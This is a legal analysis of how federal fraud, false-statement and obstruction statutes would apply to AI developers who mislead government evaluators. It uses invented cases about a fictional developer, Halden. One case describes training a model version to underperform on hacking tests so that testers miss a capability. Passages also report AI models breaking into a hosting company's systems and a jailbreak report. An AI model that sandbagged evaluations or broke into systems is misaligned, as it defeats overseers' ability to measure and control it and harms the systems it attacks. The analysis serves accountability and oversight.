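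CAISI's testing is probably a lawful function too. The closest precedent is *Haas*, where the protected function was compiling crop statistics. CAISI also produces measurements, and NIST lists "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the purposes of its agreements. If two employees agree to rig a model so that CAISI's tests miss a dangerous ability, they are planning to impair that work even if no official intends to act on the results.

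### The objection that nobody has to heed CAISI

Materiality is harder to prove because CAISI doesn't approve or block anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's action in June 2026 took the model offline, but the results seem to have had little effect on that decision. In the same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A defence lawyer could argue that a lie to CAISI cannot influence a decision, because CAISI makes none and the officials who do make decisions ignore it.

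The second half of this argument is weak, because prosecutors do not have to show that anyone acted on CAISI's findings. Officials who paid little attention to one evaluation might rely heavily on the next.

The first half is more serious, but the decision does not have to be binding. Safavian wrote to an ethics officer who could only advise him, and the D.C. Circuit still judged materiality by what that officer needed to know. CAISI similarly has to decide which tests to run, how to interpret them and what to tell other officials. A false answer about how a developer trained its model could affect all three decisions. The Seventh Circuit's broader test, whether a statement could affect "a government function", would make the prosecutors' task easier still.

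CAISI's findings can also reach people with more power. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the capabilities of Anthropic's model and later held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. Agencies could also use the findings when deciding which AI systems to buy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Test results would be useful evidence of both.

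The test in *Gaudin* complicates this, because it refers to the decision of the body the statement addresses. An export-control decision fits fairly well, since the Commerce Department makes it and CAISI belongs to that department. A Defense Department purchase fits less well. Prosecutors would want evidence that CAISI shares its results with the buyers, and NIST provides some. Evaluators from across government may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through a group of interagency experts that CAISI convenes.

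A false answer about something CAISI is testing is probably material. Prosecutors could ask a CAISI official at trial what the testers would have done if they had known the truth, much as they asked a housing official in *Moore*. They would have more trouble proving that a stray remark in a meeting was material if it did not affect any test.

The objection is even weaker against a charge under section 371. In *Concord*, Judge Friedrich held that the defraud clause does not require materiality, and *Haas* shows that the clause can apply even when the agency has no binding power.

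### Whether CAISI's testing is a "proceeding"

CAISI's lack of power matters far more under section 1505. CAISI cannot issue subpoenas or compel sworn testimony, the powers that mattered in *Kelley* and *Kirst*. It also doesn't make rules, decide cases or bring enforcement actions, so its testing falls outside *McDaniel*'s general description of section 1505.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they connected the testing to another office's proceeding. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls and can issue subpoenas. If BIS investigated a model and asked CAISI to test it, the tests could be a step in the BIS investigation. A developer that rigged them might then violate section 1505, but only if it knew about the investigation. A routine evaluation that BIS became interested in only later would not be enough.

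### The pre-release framework

In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", a category based on a model's ability to carry out or assist cyber operations (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", and help select those partners. The partners get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

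The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment process. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. It has no clause on the accuracy of the information developers provide, although the Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

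The framework itself might contain such a clause, but the White House has kept it secret. Officials planned to share the details only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unknown.

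Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and related records. The government replied on October 30 that all 30 records it had found were exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". If that document requires accurate answers, a company that received it would have fair notice of the duty, even though the public does not know about it.

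The list of withheld records also helps to show materiality. Twenty-eight of the withheld records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it took those names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Officials therefore already use commercial information to decide who gets early access. A developer that disguised a customer's identity on such a list could directly affect that decision, so the case would be simpler than one about CAISI's testing. A false answer about a model's hacking ability could similarly affect the NSA director's decision.

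A court would probably not treat that second decision as a proceeding under section 1505, because a developer enters the process by choice, the order gives the NSA no power to compel evidence, and the designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. The decision does look a little like a proceeding, since a named official applies a threshold to a particular model.

A trial would also be difficult in practice, because explaining why a false answer mattered might require an official to describe how the classified assessment works. Courts have procedures for handling classified evidence, but prosecutors may drop a charge rather than reveal what the government tests for.

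### The export-control action against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, the publicly available version of Mythos. The effect was much wider, with both models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

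The department apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards, rather than on any formal testing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision as arbitrary for that reason. But the episode helps prosecutors show materiality, because if one company's report can lead the department to restrict a model, a developer's own account of its safeguards can influence the department's decisions to impose or lift restrictions.

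OpenAI's next release shows that the government can affect a launch without a formal order. The company showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited the June 26 launch to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat, and that the government's program is now voluntary in name only.

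Section 1001 can apply whether or not a court agrees with that description. Officials considered what OpenAI had shown them, asked for a limited release, and later supported a wider one. False information about the model could have changed either decision, even if OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request.

Unlike the June order, the export regulations contain a rule on accuracy. They prohibit false or misleading statements to BIS, and the concealment of material facts, in investigations and other export-control matters. They also require people to notify BIS when a material fact they have represented changes. Where the regulations apply, a developer in Boeing's position, whose true statement had become outdated, would have a written duty to correct it, which would make a concealment charge considerably stronger.

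A BIS investigation or an export licence application to BIS would probably be a proceeding under section 1505. When a proceeding begins is less certain if officials telephone a developer to ask about a reported jailbreak. A call about whether to restrict a particular model would resemble the customs interview in *Schwartz*, but a general conversation about AI security would not.

### Whether the government's work is "lawful"

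Section 371 protects only lawful functions, so a developer might argue that the government had no authority to review its models. The June order invokes no existing statutory authority for a permitting system, as Just Security notes, and the government could not have created a mandatory one without such authority or a new law. Protect Democracy's account of the lawsuit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), goes further and asserts that the review process has no legal authority "of any kind".

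The export controls face a different challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines the "deemed export" theory, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it. One difficulty is that a model's future outputs do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have classified models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

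The more the framework works like a licensing system, the easier it is to prove that a developer's answers were material. But a secret licensing system that no statute authorizes is also easier to challenge as unlawful.

Even so, courts are unlikely to let a developer lie because it thinks the government has exceeded its powers. In *Dennis*, the union officials argued that the law requiring their affidavits was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence because the officials had chosen to deceive the government instead of challenging the law openly. It took the same approach to section 1001 in *Bryson v. United States* (1969). A developer that doubts the Commerce Department's authority can refuse to answer or go to court.

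Neither case fully settles the question, because an act of Congress required the affidavits in both. A developer could argue that a program resting on an executive order alone is different. But the government needs much less authority to examine a model that a company offers it than to forbid the company to release one. Prosecutors could also cite the government's position in the Protect Democracy case. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld the framework partly under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a statute on sharing information about cyber threats. If that Act covers the information developers provide, the framework has at least some statutory basis.

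The challenge to the export controls is weaker as a defence to deceit. Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of administering export controls, and that job includes deciding whether they apply to a new technology, even if the department sometimes decides wrongly.

### Compulsory investigations and answers to Congress

The statutes apply most easily when an agency can demand answers. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Collecting that information is within the FTC's jurisdiction and one of its lawful functions. False answers could influence what the agency investigates next. An order that lists the information required also gives a company a specific duty to disclose it.

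A company might argue that such an inquiry is a study rather than a proceeding, because the FTC was not investigating a suspected violation. The argument has some force after *Marinello*, but *Kirst* suggests that the power to compel evidence is enough to make an inquiry a proceeding. The company would not have this argument in an ordinary enforcement investigation, like the one into Uber that Sullivan obstructed.

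The form of the request matters more when developers answer questions from Congress. Sections 1001 and 1505 both cover false answers in a committee's authorized investigation, but probably not a false reply to one senator who writes out of personal interest. Neither statute requires a subpoena, so both apply to an executive who lies while testifying voluntarily in a committee's investigation, just as they do to one who is compelled to testify.

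Whether section 371 protects Congress's inquiries is less certain, though the words "the United States" are broad enough to include them. In the case that led to *Trump v. United States*, prosecutors charged a conspiracy to impair the counting and certification of presidential votes, in which Congress has a central role. They dropped the case before trial, so there was no verdict on that theory.

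### How the statutes apply to each channel

These ratings are analysis, not settled law. "Clear" means existing decisions strongly support coverage, "arguable" means both sides would have a serious case, and "doubtful" means prosecutors would probably lose. Each rating assumes prosecutors can prove the required intent and, for section 371, an agreement to deceive.

| Channel | Section 371, defraud clause | Section 1001, false statement | Section 1001, concealment | Section 1505 |
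|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Clear | Arguable | Doubtful, unless the agreement lists what the developer must disclose | Doubtful |
| Pre-release framework | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful, unless the unpublished terms require disclosure | Doubtful |
| Export-control decisions | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Arguable |
| Investigations with compulsory powers | Clear | Clear | Clear, if the demand lists the information | Clear |
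| Investigations by a congressional committee | Arguable | Clear | Arguable | Clear |
| Letters from individual members of Congress | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

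## Which misleading answers about AI safety would the statutes reach?

Prosecutors have already charged one AI company over what it told a regulator. In November 2024, Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration a false report about a crash. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have been charged, or referred to prosecutors, over its answers to a federal body, so working out where the statutes would stop requires hypothetical cases.

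### The Cruise case

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to the regulator on a video call the next morning but did not mention the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part showing the dragging from playing. Federal rules also required a written report that afternoon describing "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's description left out the dragging. The company gave the regulator a copy of the video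 the same day, but it did not correct the report then or in a second report ten days after the crash.

Prosecutors charged Cruise under section 1519, rather than section 371, 1001 or 1505, with falsifying a record to obstruct the regulator's investigation. Section 1519 applies even if no proceeding is pending, and an individual can receive up to 20 years in prison. Cruise entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It paid $500,000, the ordinary maximum for one felony count, and agreed to cooperate, run a safety compliance program and report on it every year.

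The form asked what happened after the crash, so leaving out the dragging made Cruise's report inaccurate, and prosecutors did not need to find an untrue sentence in it. Handing over the video did not correct the report, which suggests that a developer could not excuse a false summary of its tests because testers had the raw logs. Still, the attempt to show the video was good evidence that Cruise's staff were not trying to hide anything, but Cruise settled, so no jury weighed it.

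### Inquiries into frontier developers

Recent disputes about candor at frontier developers mostly concern audiences other than regulators. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its public report on the incident and of giving outside auditors too little (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal also suspected that OpenAI had limited an independent audit (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI responded to Hawley by saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither senator accused the company of lying to an agency.

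Senator Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, announced an investigation. If the subcommittee authorized it, a lie in OpenAI's reply to him could violate both section 1001 and section 1505. Senator Blumenthal's letter did not announce a committee investigation, so a false answer to it would be much harder to charge.

The FTC has gone further. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Because this is a pending investigation by an agency that can compel evidence, an executive who lied to the FTC, or hid a document it had demanded, would risk a charge under section 1505 as well as section 1001.

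### Six invented cases

The developer in these cases, Halden, and its model, Fir, are imaginary. Halden has given CAISI early access to Fir under a voluntary agreement, which provides for cooperation but does not list anything Halden must disclose. "Likely" means that prosecutors would probably win if they proved both the facts as told and that the people involved knew lying to the government was unlawful.

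A section 1505 charge is unlikely in all six cases, because CAISI's testing is probably not a proceeding. That changes if Halden gives the same answer to FTC investigators, and the table after the cases shows how.

#### 1. A flat denial

CAISI asks in writing whether any of Halden's tests showed Fir breaking into a well-defended network without help. One test did, but the head of safety and a colleague agree to hide it, and she answers "No."

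This is the easiest case, because *Brogan* held that a one-word denial can violate section 1001. Halden's best argument is that the lie was immaterial because CAISI cannot block a release, but this is weak when CAISI asked the question directly.

Materiality is also easier to prove if the results go beyond the testing center. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A conviction under section 1001 is therefore likely. Section 371 also applies, because two people agreed on the lie. If the head of safety had acted alone, only section 1001 would apply.

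#### 2. A true list of passed tests

Halden sends CAISI a report that nobody requested, headed "Safety tests passed by Fir". It accurately lists 12 tests. Fir failed three others, and two managers have agreed by message to leave those out so that CAISI will not look into them.

A false-statement case under section 1001 depends on whether the report is false. The report is presented only as a list of passes, so every word is true even in context, and a conviction is unlikely after *Thompson*. The concealment prong does not help prosecutors much either, because Halden had no specific duty to disclose the failures.

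Section 371 fits better. The managers' message shows an agreement to steer the testers away by trickery, so a conviction is likely. Halden would argue, as the prosecutors conceded in *Concord*, that leaving something out is deceitful only if the law required its disclosure, but that argument is weaker for a company that assembles a favorable list than for one that stays silent. Without the message, a conviction would be uncertain, because the managers could say that they only chose to report good news.

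The section 1001 case would be much stronger if CAISI had asked for every safety test since January. The same 12 entries would then be a false answer, as Cruise's incomplete description was.

#### 3. An accurate briefing that goes out of date

In March, Halden truthfully tells CAISI that Fir refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. In May, further training to make Fir a better programmer cuts the figure to 70 percent. Two employees notice the drop, know that CAISI is still relying on the March figure, and say nothing.

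The statement was true when Halden made it, so it cannot be a false statement under section 1001. Concealment requires a duty to disclose and probably some act of hiding. The agreement with CAISI imposes no such duty, so a conviction is unlikely.

Under section 371 the result is uncertain. Boeing admitted the crime after leaving its MCAS briefing uncorrected, but it also admitted that its pilots were responsible for updating the regulator, and one of them kept using the outdated explanation. Neither is true of Halden's employees. Prosecutors would also have to show that the two employees agreed to keep quiet, when each may have assumed the other would speak up.

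If one of them writes to CAISI in June that "as we said in March, Fir refuses nearly all such requests", that is a new false statement rather than silence, and section 1001 would probably cover it.

#### 4. A test model that differs from the released one

Halden trains a version of Fir to perform badly on hacking tasks. It submits that version to CAISI without a covering letter and releases the more capable version under the same name.

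A difference between the two models is not wrongdoing by itself, since CAISI often tests versions with weaker safeguards. The charge depends on whether Halden meant to mislead when it submitted the file. If Halden improved Fir only after the tests, the case is closer to that of the outdated briefing.

The purpose is clear here, because the only reason to train a model to fail hacking tests is to affect the results. A conviction under section 371 is likely even though Halden wrote nothing, because the special version serves the same purpose as Volkswagen's defeat device.

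The result under section 1001 is uncertain. Halden would say that a file, like the bad checks in *Williams*, is not an assertion and so cannot be false. Prosecutors would reply that by submitting "Fir" for testing, Halden implied that this was the model it planned to release. They could also use subsection (a)(1), which covers anyone who "falsifies" or conceals a material fact by a trick, and argue that falsifying requires no duty to disclose. If Halden had written "this is the release version" on the submission form, prosecutors would not need either argument.

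#### 5. A forecast the speaker may not believe

Halden's chief scientist writes to CAISI that she expects Fir's safeguards to resist attack for at least a year. Two weeks earlier, she told a colleague that the safeguards had an even chance of lasting a month. The colleague helped her draft the letter.

Her forecast is false only if she did not believe it when she sent it. The earlier remark is strong evidence that she didn't, but she may have changed her mind, and Halden might have strengthened the safeguards in between. It is therefore uncertain whether section 1001 reaches the forecast. It probably would if she had made the remark on the same day. Section 371 raises the same doubt about her belief, and it also requires that her colleague knew the forecast was insincere and agreed to use it to mislead CAISI.

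The word "we" would make the case harder still, because people at the same AI company can disagree widely about risk. Kapko reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. If a company writes "we believe the risk is low", one senior employee's higher estimate does not make the statement false. Prosecutors would need to know what the people who wrote or approved the statement believed.

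#### 6. A lie to a private auditor

Halden hires an auditing firm and tells it that software monitors every AI agent the company runs internally. Two managers know this is untrue. The auditor repeats the claim in its report, and a copy reaches CAISI.

Under section 1001, the outcome depends on how the lie was connected to CAISI's work. If the managers knew that the auditor would send its report to CAISI, they willfully caused it to make a false statement to the agency, and a conviction is likely. If the auditor wrote the report for Halden's customers and one of them later forwarded it to CAISI, a conviction is unlikely. Under *Yermian*, ignorance of the federal connection is no defence, but prosecutors must still show that the lie concerned a matter within CAISI's jurisdiction and that the managers knew the lie was unlawful. The verdict is uncertain because the facts do not include what the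 managers expected.

It is uncertain whether section 371 would apply, for a similar reason. As in the wine-grape case, prosecutors would have to prove that the managers meant to deceive the agency and not just the private firm.

Such audits are becoming more common. By early October 2026, OpenAI and other developers had accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes independent auditing, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. If developers promise to share those audits with federal officials, they will find it hard to claim they thought an auditor's questions were a private matter. Refusing an auditor access, which is closer to what the senators alleged about OpenAI, is different from lying to one.

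| Case | Section 371 | Section 1001 | Section 1505, if the answer went to FTC investigators | What the case turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flat denial | Likely | Likely | Likely | Materiality |
| 2. True list of passed tests | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Whether the list is false or only misleading |
| 3. Outdated briefing | Uncertain | Unlikely | Uncertain | Whether Halden had a duty to update it |
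| 4. Different test model | Likely | Uncertain | Likely | Intent to mislead; for section 1001, whether submitting a model asserts anything |
| 5. Doubtful forecast | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | What the speaker believed at the time |
| 6. Lie to a private auditor | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | The link between the lie and the agency's work |

The outdated briefing remains uncertain even in an FTC investigation, because *Sullivan* left open whether section 1505 covers withholding without a duty to disclose.

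### Foreign and state bodies

A lie to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is not a statement to a US agency. A lie to an EU body such as the European Commission is not one either. Whether the developer has committed an offence there depends on British or EU law.

The same is true of state officials. In October 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the security of its models, as Duball reports. A false answer to it would be a matter for California law, even if OpenAI had committed a federal crime by giving a federal agency the same answer.

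Federal law can still apply if the other body is a route to a US agency, as California's air regulator was for Volkswagen and the city of Milwaukee was for Moore. If the British institute and CAISI tested a model together, a developer that knew about the joint test and lied to the British testers could be conspiring to impair CAISI's work. But if the British testers merely mentioned the developer's answer to CAISI a year later, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the developer had meant to deceive a US agency.

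State reporting rules may create more of these links. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets officials share developers' incident reports with other government bodies. Officials can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, and the developer then sends New York a copy of its federal report. In that case, a single false report would break federal law and could also break state law.

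### What an agency can ask for

CAISI could make several of the six cases easier to prove without any new statute. To prevent the selective list, it could ask for every test since a given date, including those Halden stopped early. For the substituted model, it could ask whether the file is identical to the planned release and, if not, what differs. It could also record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the released version. For forecasts, it could ask for the highest and lowest estimates Halden's staff had produced.

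A developer can decline to answer, but CAISI then knows that something is missing. It would not know that if the developer reported only the tests its model passed.

CAISI could also require an executive to certify the answers under section 1001, with a clause modeled on paragraph 30 of Boeing's 2021 agreement. An executive who signed would find it hard to claim later that they thought lying was legal or that the answer did not matter. If the clause stated that CAISI would rely on a private audit, it could also cover what the company tells its auditors.

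Neither measure solves the problem of the outdated briefing, where every statement was true when Halden made it. That problem requires a duty to update, like the one in the export-control regulations. CAISI could write such a duty into its agreements, requiring a developer to report within, say, five working days that an earlier answer is no longer accurate. A regulation would be safer, because it is still uncertain whether breaking a contractual promise can support a concealment charge. The wording must also be compulsory, unlike that of New York's law, under which a developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may file an amended report".

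### Laws that name misleading statements

Section 1001 does not include the word "misleading", but California and New York have put it in their laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), prohibits a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same words.

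Neither clause specifies an audience. On its wording, California's could cover a misleading statement to CAISI, including the selective list that section 1001 probably would not reach. But the statement has to be about catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack, that means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological weapons and a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The clause would not cover a misleading answer about a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

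Both states exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because a developer must satisfy both conditions, an honest but careless statement might break these laws, although it would not be a crime under section 1001. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to add this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

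The federal proposal would cover more kinds of misleading statement but apply in fewer situations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would forbid developers to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding," certain subjects. The words "false impression" clearly cover a true but misleading account. However, the clause applies only to the report that a developer would have to publish when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so it would not cover a conversation with CAISI.

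| Law | Statements covered | Maximum civil penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | $1 million per violation | Signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate |
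| FRONTIER Act, text of July 22, 2026 | Knowing inaccuracies and false impressions in required reports on new models | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | A bill, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

None of these clauses creates a crime. In New York, the ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The daily penalties in the federal bill could add up much faster, to as much as $90 million for a misleading report left uncorrected for 90 days.

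The FRONTIER Act might do more for candor through its disclosure duties than through its false-statement clause. Developers would have to publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment they conducted on a new model under their own safety frameworks. A developer that hid a failed assessment would breach a specific federal duty to disclose, which prosecutors lacked in *Safavian*. Prosecutors would still have to connect a report on a public website to an agency's work. The connection would be easier to show for audits, because the largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors who send their reports directly to the Commerce Department. The assessor would certify that the report "does not omit any material information", and a company that lied to the assessor would know that the lie would reach the department.

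### Whether liability makes developers say less

Liability for misleading statements could lead companies to say less. In the comments on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter argues that a company can always avoid the risk of making a misleading statement by not talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another, tlevin, replies that the penalty does more good than harm if the law also requires companies to disclose enough detail. The first commenter accepts that this may be true of required reports but points out that nothing requires a company to write a blog post or give an interview.

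That exchange is about incentives, and neither participant offers evidence of how companies have behaved. Still, the distinction is a good one, and it favors the FRONTIER Act's approach of penalizing only what a developer must publish. California's clause also covers the blog post, so a researcher who wants to warn the public about a model might find that the company's lawyers prefer silence, although the good-faith exemption should protect a sincere and reasonable warning.

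The objection has some force for CAISI, because its testing is voluntary. A developer worried about prosecution could send fewer staff to meetings, route every answer through lawyers, or leave the program. CAISI's greatest loss would probably be the informal conversations in which an engineer mentions an odd result that nobody has explained yet.

Yet section 1001 already applies to voluntary statements, and five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI anyway. They also have reasons to stay in those agreements, since the government has shown that it can delay a release or take a model offline. The statute does not punish honest mistakes, and a company may still decline to answer a question. It does bar companies from knowingly giving false answers, and CAISI would be better off without those.

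Companies also restrict what outsiders learn for reasons other than criminal liability, and removing that liability would not change those restrictions. Duball notes that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, which the company described as mishandling sensitive information.

Careful drafting can reduce the chilling effect. An agency could require certification only for a short list of written questions and tell developers that it does not expect the same precision in a phone call. It could also promise not to refer an error to prosecutors if the developer corrects it within a set time. This promise would not bind the Justice Department, but it would give an engineer who spots a mistake in an earlier answer a reason to report it.
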